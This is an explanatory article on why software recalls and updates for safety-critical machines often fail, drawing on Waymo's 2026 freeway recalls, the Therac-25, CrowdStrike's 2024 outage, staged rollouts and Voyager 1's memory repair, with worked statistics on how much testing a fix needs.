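Waymo tried repeatedly in 2026 to fix problems with its cars' freeway driving. One car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

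In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed these events to cars failing to recognise a construction zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The new software improved recognition of construction zones, changed the cars' priorities and slowed them when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote assistants more to do. Every driverless car had the software by 29 June.

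This recall, too, reached a completion rate of 100 per cent, but the hazard returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo released another update, intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had coned off for construction. The next day, a Waymo briefly used the shoulder while trying to overtake police cars that were slowing traffic.

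California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar it from the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and on 19 November filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles and eleven incidents, none involving a collision or injury. Reuters reported that the company was still working on a final remedy (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, Claims Journal, 2026), and the cars are staying off freeways for now.

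The June and November filings describe slightly different defects. The June recall covers only construction zones and the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the November recall covers closed freeway lanes in general and includes the sixth generation. In practice the two overlap heavily. The cars that drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November did what the seven cars had done in May, and the danger to road workers was the same. Waymo may have fixed the May fault and then encountered a different one that causes the same behavior, or it may never have fixed the first. Only a root cause could settle this, and Waymo had not announced one by late November. The answer matters less than it might seem for judging the remedy's effectiveness, because NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) had stated that the June remedy was meant to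 detect and avoid construction zones.

A filing can also record full completion when the remedy is only temporary. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in May 2026 after some drove onto flooded roads, and every car had already received an "interim remedy" by 20 April. This remedy limited where and when the cars could drive, through tighter weather restrictions and updated maps. NHTSA listed the final remedy as under development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

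American Bazaar counted the June freeway recall as Waymo's sixth (*Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones*, 2026). The number partly reflects Waymo's candour, since it reported events in which nobody was hurt. Waymo also owns all the cars, so absent or reluctant owners don't hinder its recalls as they do others. If reaching the cars were the main difficulty with software defects, Waymo's would be the easiest in the industry to fix.

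### Why learned driving behaviour is hard to patch

In an ordinary program, a fault is usually in a specific part of the code. A programmer who finds that a timer counts in the wrong unit can change the line, run the program on the input that used to fail, and check that it now works. The same input will then work in every copy of the corrected program.

Driving systems rely heavily on machine learning. Engineers show a neural network many examples of a task, such as recognising a bus or predicting where a cyclist will go next, instead of writing rules for it. A training procedure then adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the examples well enough. No individual weight means "stop for school buses". If the trained network makes a mistake, engineers can retrain it with more examples, change how the rest of the system uses its output, or add a hand-written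 rule on top. Retraining changes many weights together, so it can unintentionally alter behaviour in other situations.

Waymo's description of the school bus fault suggests how hard it can be to trace a defect to one wrong line of code. The feature for not obstructing other vehicles was sensible and had worked acceptably for a long time. The cars misbehaved when it operated together with a new method of predicting what others will do, which was an ordinary improvement. Engineers could have removed the feature, but then a robotaxi might block a bus that was trying to leave, so they changed the feature's priority instead.

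A strict rule would not fully solve the problem either. "Never pass a school bus with its stop arm out" works only if the system correctly detects that the vehicle is a school bus and that its signals are active, which was the question the car in Austin sent to Michigan. If engineers let the system treat signals as active on weak evidence, it will stop for parked buses and hold up traffic, but if they require strong evidence, it will sometimes drive past children. Better sensors and training can reduce both kinds of error, but some of each will remain.

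The freeway recall has a similar pattern. The software had to avoid hazards and also keep out of lanes closed by cones, and it sometimes gave the wrong one priority. A correction that balances the two properly for one arrangement of cones in Phoenix may not do so for another in San Francisco.

Testing before release helps, and companies can replay recorded incidents in simulation thousands of times with small changes. Waymo installed its school bus fix only after what it called successful validation. But engineers tend to choose test scenarios that resemble the failures they already know about. For example, a simulation built from cars that drove off to clear the way for a bus would not have included a remote assistant misreading a picture.

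A patch to a driving system lowers the probability of an error, so its success should be judged statistically, by estimating how much that probability has fallen and how confident anyone can be in that estimate.

### How many encounters a fix needs

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much trouble-free experience is enough, called the rule of three. Suppose a car has some fixed probability *p* of wrongly passing a stopped school bus each time it meets one, and that the encounters are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* encounters without a single failure is

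(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To show with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below some limit, *n* must be large enough that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 the exact answer is 2,995 encounters, or about 3,000. A hundred perfect encounters, which would impress most passengers, show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 100.

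Each failure makes the test longer.

| Failures observed | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

A good update can easily be followed by a failure. If the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, the chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a failure is only about 22 per cent. At 1 in 10,000, it is about 74 per cent. A single violation after a Waymo update therefore does not prove that the update did nothing.

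A large fleet can collect this evidence quickly. Suppose 3,000 robotaxis each meet a stopped school bus once a school week (NHTSA has asked for the true figure). The fleet would reach 3,000 encounters in one week. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would be poor for a fleet of that size, since it would mean about three violations a week, or 108 in a 36-week school year. For the fleet to average one violation a year, the rate would have to be 1 in 108,000. Demonstrating that would take about 324,000 encounters without a failure, or three school years. Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then, and strictly, the count starts again with each version.

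Showing that a fix has helped takes far less evidence than showing that the product is safe enough. If the old software failed once in 200 encounters, 600 encounters without a failure would be enough to show that the new version is better. A manufacturer can therefore correctly say within days that an update has helped, though establishing that the product is safe enough takes much longer.

Assuming that encounters are independent overstates the evidence from trips without incident. All 13 freeway incidents behind the June recall happened on just three dates, seven of them on 18 May. If one car mishandles a set of cones, the next is likely to do the same, because both have the same software. For the same reason, a thousand clean trips past a single well-marked construction site provide little more evidence than one trip. The encounters also have to resemble those the cars will face later.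 Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and the incidents reported for the November recall begin on 1 October. If no incidents occurred in between, the June update would have looked like a success for 14 weeks.

The same calculation applies to the zero citations since March. If the cars had *N* encounters with stopped buses in that time, the citation rate per encounter is probably below 3 ÷ *N*. That would be impressive with 100,000 encounters but not with 1,000. The violation rate could be higher in either case, because some violations don't lead to citations.

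### When the remedy depends on the driver

Tesla's Autopilot recall of December 2023 shows another way an installed update can fall short. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA had found a pattern of crashes in which drivers were not paying attention, though they often had enough time to see the hazard and avoid it. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to a recall. Its update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on the steering feature, and suspended drivers from using that feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

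The defect lay partly in how drivers responded to the car, so the software could work as written and still not remove it. NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, in April 2024, when about nine in ten cars had the update. In the opening document, the agency cited crashes in updated cars and its preliminary tests of them. It also noted Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could readily reverse it.

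Tesla's server counts a car as remedied even if its owner never opts in to the optional part of the remedy. The recall eventually reached a completion rate of 98.8 per cent, which accurately measures the share of cars with the new software. The share with every part of the remedy switched on must be lower unless nobody declined the optional part, and Tesla's quarterly reports do not give it. To work out how many cars the recall made safer, one would need to know that share and how much the new alerts change what drivers do.

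The following month NHTSA wrote to Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes in which updated cars may have been using Autopilot. As with the school buses, the count has to be turned into a rate, and the best comparison would be crashes per mile driven on Autopilot before and after the update, on similar roads. Changes in drivers' habits could also affect that rate. If the extra alerts annoyed careful drivers into switching Autopilot off, the remaining users might crash more often per mile even though the system was no more dangerous. NHTSA asked Tesla for extensive data of this kind. The query was still open in late 2025, a year and a half after it began, and NHTSA had published no finding on whether the remedy was adequate.

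### The Therac-25

Machine learning and distracted drivers do not explain all of these failures. The best-known failures of software remedies involved the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s whose programs were small by modern standards and used no machine learning. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. The machine made X-rays by firing a far more powerful electron beam at a metal target, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the powerful beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place, the patient received a massive overdose. Earlier machines had independent hardware to prevent this, but AECL left much of the job to software on the Therac-25.

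In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received such an overdose. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected a brief failure in one of the switches that reported the turntable's position, and changed the switch arrangement and the software so that an error in one switch would no longer make the machine register the wrong position. The company then announced that its analysis showed a safety improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. In its report to the FDA, it admitted that it could not be sure of the cause.

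At least four more overdoses followed on machines in Washington state and Texas. In March and April 1986, two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses after the operator typed the wrong treatment mode and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished editing in that time, part of the program did not register the change. AECL's engineers at first failed to reproduce this fault as well. The hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it after practising until they could enter the data fast enough. As a first remedy, AECL told hospitals to disable the key that moved the cursor up the screen.

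Another patient received an overdose in January 1987 because of a separate fault. The program added one to a variable on every pass through a set-up routine. The variable could hold only the values 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. Zero meant that the turntable's position did not need to be checked, and if the operator pressed a button at that instant, the machine skipped the check. The correction was trivial, since the program only had to store a fixed nonzero number.

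AECL's factor of 100,000 may have been a fair estimate for the failure it had imagined, but it did not cover faults left out of the analysis, and nobody had evidence that the switch had caused the Hamilton accident. Experience with the eleven Therac-25s in use could not have confirmed the figure either. If the old machine had given one overdose in every 10,000 treatments, an improvement of that size would mean one in a billion, and confirming that rate by the rule of three would require three billion treatments without an accident.

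In the Tyler case, engineers eventually had a sequence of keystrokes that reliably reproduced the fault, so they could test a correction against it. They never had such a sequence for the Hamilton case. Leveson and Turner concluded that fixing each software error as it was found had not made the machine safe. The changes AECL finally agreed with the FDA included independent hardware that could shut off the beam whatever the software did.

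## The risk and cost of changing safety-critical software

An update that removes one hazard can introduce another. Waymo's cars started driving past school buses after a software release, and one Tesla update caused blank camera screens, which the next update fixed. In a study of fixes to four operating systems, about one in seven to one in four were wrong. Makers of safety-critical machines can reduce the share of faulty fixes by testing, but testing takes weeks or months, during which the old defect goes on hurting people.

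### Easy to change, hard to change correctly

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, has made the best-known case against treating software as easy to fix. She argues in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that anyone can change a program easily, but changing it correctly is very difficult. It becomes more difficult as the program ages, because each change erodes the original design a little. Programmers also seldom write down the assumptions behind their decisions, so people who later change the program break those assumptions without knowing it.

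NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter this way in September 1999. By the developers' account, they had reused ground software from an earlier Mars mission and replaced one equation because the new spacecraft's thrusters were a different size. The thrusters' supplier gave the new equation in imperial units. The old version had included a factor of 4.45 to convert pounds of force into newtons, but nobody had labelled it in the code, and the team did not notice it. The new program therefore understated the effect of every thruster firing, and the orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere too low. The team had tested the program's output against a hand calculation, but that calculation contained the same mistake.

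A year earlier, controllers had lost contact for four months with SOHO, a solar observatory run by NASA and the European Space Agency. The operations team had revised its command procedures to save money and reduce wear on the gyroscopes. Whoever revised one of the procedures did not know that a software function had to be switched back on each time a particular gyroscope was stopped, information that colleagues had passed on by email. The team did little testing or review of the changes, Leveson writes, "perhaps because they were considered to be minor". A problem had appeared in a simulation, but engineers were still analysing it when the team began using the new procedures.

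Leaving software alone can be dangerous too. The builders of the Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from the Ariane 4, on the principle that nobody should change a working program without need. Leveson calls the principle well founded. But the Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as the Ariane 4, and the figure for that speed grew too large for the 16 bits of memory the program allowed it. The part of the program that failed served no purpose after lift-off, but its failure shut down both the guidance computer and the backup, which was running the same program. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence.

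Leveson (2013) explained to a mailing list of safety engineers, in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, that a program's safety depends on its own logic, the computer it runs on, the machine it controls and the surroundings, so a change in any of these can make it unsafe. A Honda recall of November 2025 involved several of these factors. Honda had added functions to a control module. They drew more current, which created more electrical noise and corrupted messages inside the module. The module then treated the errors as a processor fault and reset itself, and the car could lose drive power on the road. An engineer who read only the new code would have been unlikely to foresee this.

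Leveson chose her cases because software contributed to the accidents, so they are good evidence of how changes go wrong but not of how often they do.

### Changes that look small

*The "Small" Change Fallacy for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) argues that the number of lines changed in a program is no guide to the danger, because one wrong character can cause a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, therefore objects when companies avoid retesting by arguing that a program's long clean record still applies after they alter a few lines, which is a common practice. The paper also criticises NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles for asking for a new safety assessment only after "significant" changes. To know whether a change is significant, a company would need to have done much of the assessment already.

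In 2022, Toyota had to recall cars because of a condition added to their stability control software. If a driver switches stability control off, it is supposed to come back on when the car is restarted. The software checked a list of conditions before restoring it, and the added one required the driver's foot to be off the brake. If the driver held the brake down while switching the car off and on again, stability control stayed off.

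Koopman and colleagues allow one possible exception, for a company with a very rigorous way of analysing changes. The analysis has to cover design documents as well as code, and it works badly on programs with high coupling, whose parts depend on one another in complicated ways. Suppose a program has 20 parts and each exchanges data only with two neighbours. An engineer who changes one part can begin by examining two others. If all 20 read and write the same stretch of memory, the engineer has to examine the other 19, and then whatever those 19 affect.

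A one-line correction is probably less risky on average than a rewrite, and this is consistent with Koopman and colleagues' argument. A company may reasonably spend less time analysing a short change than a long one, as long as it analyses the change before deciding that it is harmless.

### What has to happen after a change

Engineers use three overlapping methods to check a change. Suppose they change how a brake controller smooths its wheel-speed reading, and the reading now arrives 20 milliseconds later.

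In change-impact analysis, engineers trace everything the change could affect. The anti-lock brakes, stability control, automatic emergency braking and speedometer may all use the reading, so the engineers check what timing each one was designed for. At 30 metres a second (about 67 miles an hour), the car travels 60 centimetres in 20 milliseconds, which hardly matters for the speedometer but might matter for the brakes.

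Regression testing means rerunning the old tests, including those for unchanged parts, and comparing the results with the earlier ones. It takes little work once the tests are automated, but it can find only the faults that those tests expose. Revalidation tests the whole product in use, so for brake software it would include driving real cars on ice.

The FDA's 2002 guidance on software validation recommends roughly this sequence to medical device makers. After any change, they should analyse its effect on the entire software system as well as the changed part, then do enough regression testing to show that unchanged but vulnerable parts still work. The guidance gives much the same reason as Koopman, that a seemingly insignificant change in one place can cause a serious problem in another.

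Carmakers follow ISO 26262, an international standard that grades functions from A to D by risk. Brakes and steering are typically grade D, which has the strictest requirements. According to *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Irvine, and the engineering company Bosch, revalidating software under the standard often takes months. The assessment for grade D covers the entire chain from sensors through computers to motors and mechanical linkages, so correcting one program can require testing equipment that contains no software.

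The Space Shuttle's flight software shows how much work it takes to change safety-critical software carefully. NASA had learned from earlier spacecraft not to rush verification to save time, and it gave every change the same professional attention throughout the Shuttle's life, according to Leveson's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019). She dismisses the legend that the software had no bugs, but says that very few errors appeared in flight. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) records that about 275 people worked to support the software. Even so, NASA avoided changes where it could. Astronauts had thousands of extra duties because giving them more to do was safer than changing the code, according to a 1998 University of Washington lecture slide, *Why does it change?*

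No carmaker could afford to use the Shuttle's software process for every program in a car, and a fault in the radio would not justify the expense. The Shuttle shows that software updates can achieve the low error rate people hope for, but at a cost that removes much of the reason for preferring them.

### How often fixes are wrong

The most useful figures on faulty fixes come from operating systems. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan et al., 2011) examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users.

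Concurrency bugs were the hardest to fix, and 39 per cent of the fixes for them were incorrect. These bugs occur when two parts of a program run at the same time and the result depends on which acts first. The editing fault behind the Therac-25 overdoses at Tyler was of this type. The study also supports Leveson's view that knowledge of a program fades, because 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files before.

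These rates do not transfer directly to brakes or pacemakers. Most operating-system bugs endanger nobody, and operating-system developers generally test less than ISO 26262 requires. An incorrect fix may also leave the original bug in place rather than create a new one. But the FDA traced most of the medical software recalls it studied to changes made after release, which suggests that changes introduce defects in more careful industries too. The most useful figure would be the share of safety updates to cars that introduce a new hazard, but nobody seems to have published it.

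If fixes are sometimes harmful, some defects may not be worth fixing. Edward Adams of IBM studied this question in 1984, when IBM regularly sent customers corrections for faults that other customers had found. A customer could install them all as a precaution or wait until a fault caused trouble. Adams treated each defect as causing trouble at random, at its own average rate, and found that the rates differed enormously. Most of the benefit of preventive fixes came from removing the few defects that caused trouble often, and users tended to find those early. Once a program had accumulated several hundred months of use across all customers, a typical customer was better off leaving most newly found defects unfixed until they caused trouble.

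Invented numbers can illustrate his reasoning. Suppose a defect would cause a failure for a given user once in 1,000 years, and the user will keep the program for ten. The user has about a 1 in 100 chance of ever encountering the defect. If the fix has a 1 in 20 chance of causing an equally bad failure over the same ten years, it is five times as likely to do harm as good. If the defect instead caused a failure once a year, the same fix would prevent about ten failures and would be worth installing.

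The comparison is the same for a large fleet. Across a million cars, the rare defect would cause about 10,000 failures in ten years, and the fix would cause 50,000 on average. But the comparison changes with the severity of the failure, because an IBM customer could wait for a fault to appear and then correct it, while a car owner cannot sensibly wait for the brakes to fail once. For a rare but deadly defect, the better lesson from Adams is that the manufacturer usually has time to test the fix properly.

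### CrowdStrike and Jeep

The largest recent failure of an update came from CrowdStrike, an American computer security company. Its Falcon software runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, to detect attacks. A serious error there stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the update disabled millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). It affected airlines, banks and health services, among others, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*.

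CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The update contained patterns for the software to match against activity on the computer. Since February, the definition of one type of pattern had listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for almost five months because every pattern of that type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last place, so the program didn't need to read the missing input. One of the patterns released on 19 July required a specific value there. When the program tried to read the 21st input, it read memory past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

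CrowdStrike had tested this part of its product several times. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field, and a stress test in March used a pattern that matched any value. A separate program checked new patterns before release, but it was written on the assumption that 21 inputs would be available. Four earlier patterns had also worked for customers, which was one of the company's reasons for releasing the next ones. Those patterns had run on many computers without trouble, but none had required the software to read the missing 21st input, the step that caused the crash.

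CrowdStrike released changes it regarded as code in stages, first to its own staff, then to volunteers, and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent new patterns to all customers at once because it classed them as configuration data. The US Air Force lost a satellite in 1999 because of a similar distinction. An engineer mistyped a constant in a data file for a Titan rocket, which then left the satellite in a useless orbit. Leveson reports that the independent testers had checked the program using default values and never tried the constants used in the flight.

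Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Windows loads the Falcon driver early as it starts, so a machine could crash again before it downloaded the corrected file, and technicians had to repair many by hand. About 99 per cent of Falcon installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

CrowdStrike released the patterns quickly because they detect new methods of attack, and customers are exposed until the patterns arrive. After the failure, it kept the rapid updates but began testing each pattern individually and releasing it in stages. It also let customers control when to accept each one.

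In October 2025 an infotainment update caused some Jeep plug-in hybrids to lose power while they were being driven. Owners who had not installed the update were advised not to, and those who had were told to avoid the hybrid and electric modes. A faulty update is usually more dangerous in a car than in an ordinary computer, because a car that loses power on a motorway puts people at risk immediately.

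Few owners would expect new software for a car's screen to affect its motors. The computer scientist Michael Jackson cites a comparable case at a nuclear power station, where the control system shut down the reactor after someone updated a connected data-collection system. The shutdown at least left the reactor in a safe state. Both cases support Koopman's warning about coupling, because each update was to equipment that most people would have considered less critical.

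### When more testing costs lives

Testing an update delays the remedy, so too much testing can do more harm than too little. Suppose that a defect causes 0.1 crashes a day across a fleet, and that an update released now has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious new fault, which would cause 70 crashes before the manufacturer withdrew it. Another 30 days of testing would cut that chance to 1 per cent. This would prevent an average of 2.8 crashes from the new fault, but the existing defect would cause 3 during the delay.

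The extra testing is worthwhile if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *d* × *t*

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of a bad update before and after the testing, *H* is the number of crashes a bad update would cause, *d* is the number of crashes a day from the old defect and *t* is the number of days. Here the left side is 0.04 × 70 = 2.8 crashes avoided, and the right side is 0.1 × 30 = 3 crashes suffered while waiting. The company should release the update now, though only just. If the old defect caused one crash every 50 days instead of every ten, waiting would cost 0.6 crashes and the testing would be well worth it.

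Testing also tends to find the obvious faults first. If ten days of testing cut the chance of a bad update from 5 to 2 per cent, they would prevent 2.1 crashes, while the delay would allow one. The next 20 days would prevent only 0.7 more and allow another two. The best plan would then be to test for about ten days, which anyone comparing only no testing with 30 days of testing would have missed.

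A manufacturer can estimate *d* from crash reports but can only guess the other numbers. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that 5 per cent is not too high a guess for the chance that a lightly tested fix is wrong, although most wrong fixes would do much less damage than 70 crashes.

### Releasing to a few cars first

A staged release partly avoids this dilemma. The manufacturer sends the update to a small share of the fleet, often called the canaries, and watches for problems before widening the release. If only 1 per cent of the cars in the example receive the bad update, the expected number of crashes falls from 70 to 0.7.

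The weakness is that 0.7 crashes may well be none. Suppose that a bad update would cause its 70 crashes at random over one week, and the trial also lasts a week. The number of crashes among the trial cars then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is

*e*^(−0.7) ≈ 0.50

Half the time, the trial would produce no crashes, and the company would then send a dangerous update to everybody. A trial with 10 per cent of the cars would cause seven crashes on average, but the chance of seeing none would fall to about 1 in 1,100.

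The table compares the plans, leaving out crashes that the old defect would cause while engineers wrote a second update.

| Plan | Crashes from the old defect while waiting | Expected crashes from a bad update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to all at once | 0 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Test for 30 more days, then release to all | 3.00 | 0.70 | 3.70 |
| 1% of cars for a week, trial reveals any fault | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
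| 1% of cars for a week, only a crash reveals the fault | 0.69 | 1.77 | 2.47 |
| 10% of cars for a week, only a crash reveals the fault | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.98 |

Even the trial that misses half the bad updates is better than 30 days of testing. What the manufacturer can observe matters as much as the size of the trial. If the fault also produced 20 recorded warnings for every crash, such as a computer resetting itself, the 1 per cent trial would produce about 14 warnings on average, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a million. Somebody would still have to check the right records. A large fleet already has crashes every day for other reasons, so a single crash could easily pass without anyone connecting it to the update.

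Trials can also miss faults that depend on the season or the place. A week-long trial in June, for example, would barely test how the software handles ice. Waymo's cars drove on freeways for about 14 weeks after an update before the first incidents that led to the company's next recall. The pace of the release matters too. Tesla had been sending out a faulty camera update for about a week before its engineers learned of the problem.

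The people in the trial accept a higher risk for that week so that everyone else has a lower one. In the example, the old defect would cause 0.007 crashes among the trial cars in a week, while the update would cause 0.035 on average, five times as many. It seems fair to use volunteers or the company's own cars, but those drivers may differ from ordinary owners in ways that hide a fault.

### Undoing and limiting a change

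Rolling back a bad update reduces the harm if the manufacturer notices the problem in time, but it also brings back the old defect. An automatic rollback at start-up would not help with a version that starts properly and later cuts the power on a motorway. A control unit with room for two copies of its software is safer to update, though Liu and colleagues point out that such designs either leave some of the risk or make the hardware considerably more expensive.

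Their own system, Patchlings, uses hotpatching, the correction of a program while it runs. It is meant to confine a patch so tightly that engineers need to recheck only a small part of the software. Developers put placeholders throughout the original program before the car goes on sale. When the program reaches a placeholder, it checks for a patch that applies to that place and to the current task. If it finds one, it runs the patch and then runs or skips the original section. Other tasks that use the same section run as before.

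Patchlings is also designed to keep a patch from disturbing the program's timing. A braking task may have to finish within a fixed number of milliseconds, so a patch that slows it down could be dangerous even if it computes the right answer. The developers therefore give each task some spare time from the start. If a task needs at most 6 milliseconds, they might allow it 7. A patch that takes at most 0.2 milliseconds uses part of the spare millisecond, and the task idles for the other 0.8, so it still takes 7 milliseconds and the timing of the rest of the system doesn't change.

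When Liu and colleagues tested Patchlings on a circuit board of the kind used in cars, it added a delay of 3 to 4 microseconds at each patched place and made the software 6 to 7 per cent larger. They also used it to correct real security flaws. Patchlings cannot help cars whose software lacks the placeholders, and a patch cannot change just a few instructions in the middle of a section. The timing guarantee depends on developers correctly estimating the longest running times. Patchlings is not certified under ISO 26262, because a carmaker would have to certify the entire system around it.

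A larger limitation is that the system confines a patch's effects only within the computer. If a patched task sends a different command to the brakes, the whole car behaves differently, and its other computers receive different sensor readings. Engineers can recheck less of the program, but they still have to consider how the patch will affect the car.

Regulatory approval can also delay changes. A manufacturer may need the FDA's permission before making a significant change to a medical device, which is awkward for machine-learning software because its makers expect to retrain it regularly. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA explained how manufacturers can get such changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its original application, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits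 and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application.

A company might obtain permission to retrain a program that finds tumours in X-rays, provided that each new version detects at least as many tumours as the last on a fixed set of test images. The company then does not have to wait for the regulator to approve each version, but it still has to do the testing. Such a plan suits improvements much better than emergency repairs, because a manufacturer cannot describe in advance the correction for a defect it has not yet found. The manufacturer also cannot use a plan to give the device a new medical purpose.

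### Proofs in place of tests

A test shows what a program does with one input, while a formal proof can show that the program has some property for every input, and a computer can check each step of the proof. Writing such proofs used to take far too much work for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, the kernel of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. AI systems can now write many such proofs themselves.

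Using AI to maintain machine-checked proofs could remove much of the cost of revalidating the properties they cover. After a change, an AI system can try to repair the proof, and the computer will reject it if the property no longer holds. A proof that CrowdStrike's program never read past the end of its list would have failed in February 2024, when the mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs first appeared, even if no one had thought of a test without a wildcard.

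A proof may still cover less than "every input" suggests. It might show only that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, as long as the program does one thing at a time. Such a proof would not cover the concurrency bugs that Yin and colleagues found hardest to fix.

Proofs also depend on somebody stating the right property. Leveson argues that almost all aerospace accidents involving software came from flawed requirements, and that the programs did exactly what their designers intended. She cites Robyn Lutz's study of 387 errors found while testing software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came most often from wrong requirements or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

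Engineers could have proved that the Mars Climate Orbiter's software never misused memory, and the software could still have sent the spacecraft too low. A proof about units would have caught the mistake, but only if someone had specified that the result must be in newtons and had included the supplier's equation in the check. Writing such a specification is harder for a robotaxi, because nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a school bus with its lights flashing.

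## Software remedies for physical defects

A software update can change how a machine uses a cracked part or a failed chip, though it cannot repair the damage. Engineers used this approach in 2024 to restore the data from the Voyager 1 space probe, which was 15 billion miles from Earth. Carmakers have had less success. General Motors (GM) tried two software remedies for defective batteries before it decided to replace them, and Ford has issued five recalls over fuel injectors that can crack and leak.

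An update can deal with a physical fault in three ways:

- A workaround lets the machine do its full job without the faulty part.
- Mitigation reduces the load on the part or warns that it is failing.
- A switch-off disables the function that makes the fault dangerous.

Two questions help to tell them apart. Would the hazard return if somebody put the old software back? And what has the owner lost?

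| Remedy | Hazard with the new software | Hazard if the old software returns | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical repair | Gone | Still gone | A workshop visit |
| Workaround | Gone | Returns | Nothing noticeable |
| Mitigation | Reduced | Returns in full | Often some range, power or convenience |
| Switch-off | Gone while the function is off | Returns | The function |

An updated machine sometimes ends up running its old software again. Its control unit may roll back after a failed installation, or a workshop may fit a second-hand unit that still has the earlier version. If the faulty part is still in the machine, the original hazard returns, probably without the owner knowing.

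### Voyager 1

Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023, although it still obeyed commands. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the mission for NASA, traced the fault to the flight data system, a computer that packages measurements for transmission (*NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth*, 2024).

EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft* explains how the engineers found the cause. On 1 March 2024 they sent a command that made the computer jump to a different point in its program. The reply, two days later, included a copy of the computer's memory, and about 3 per cent of it was corrupt. The memory holds 8,192 words of 16 bits each, spread over 512 chips, and each chip stores one bit of 256 different words. One dead chip had therefore corrupted 256 words, a 32nd of the memory. The memory in the probe's backup computer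 had failed in 1981.

The engineers decided to move the affected code to working chips. No free space was large enough for all of it, so they divided it into sections. A 256-word program, for example, might be split among three gaps of about 90 words each. Each section except the last must end with an instruction to jump to the next, and any instruction elsewhere that refers to a moved word needs the new address. JPL sent the first relocated code on 18 April. Because a radio signal takes 22.5 hours each way, the team did not learn until 20 April that the change had worked. By June all four instruments still in use were returning data.

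No test equipment or simulator for the computer survived, so the engineers checked the new code only by reading it. That level of checking would be unacceptable for a car's brakes, but without the new code the probe would have sent nothing useful, and a mistake could not have hurt anyone.

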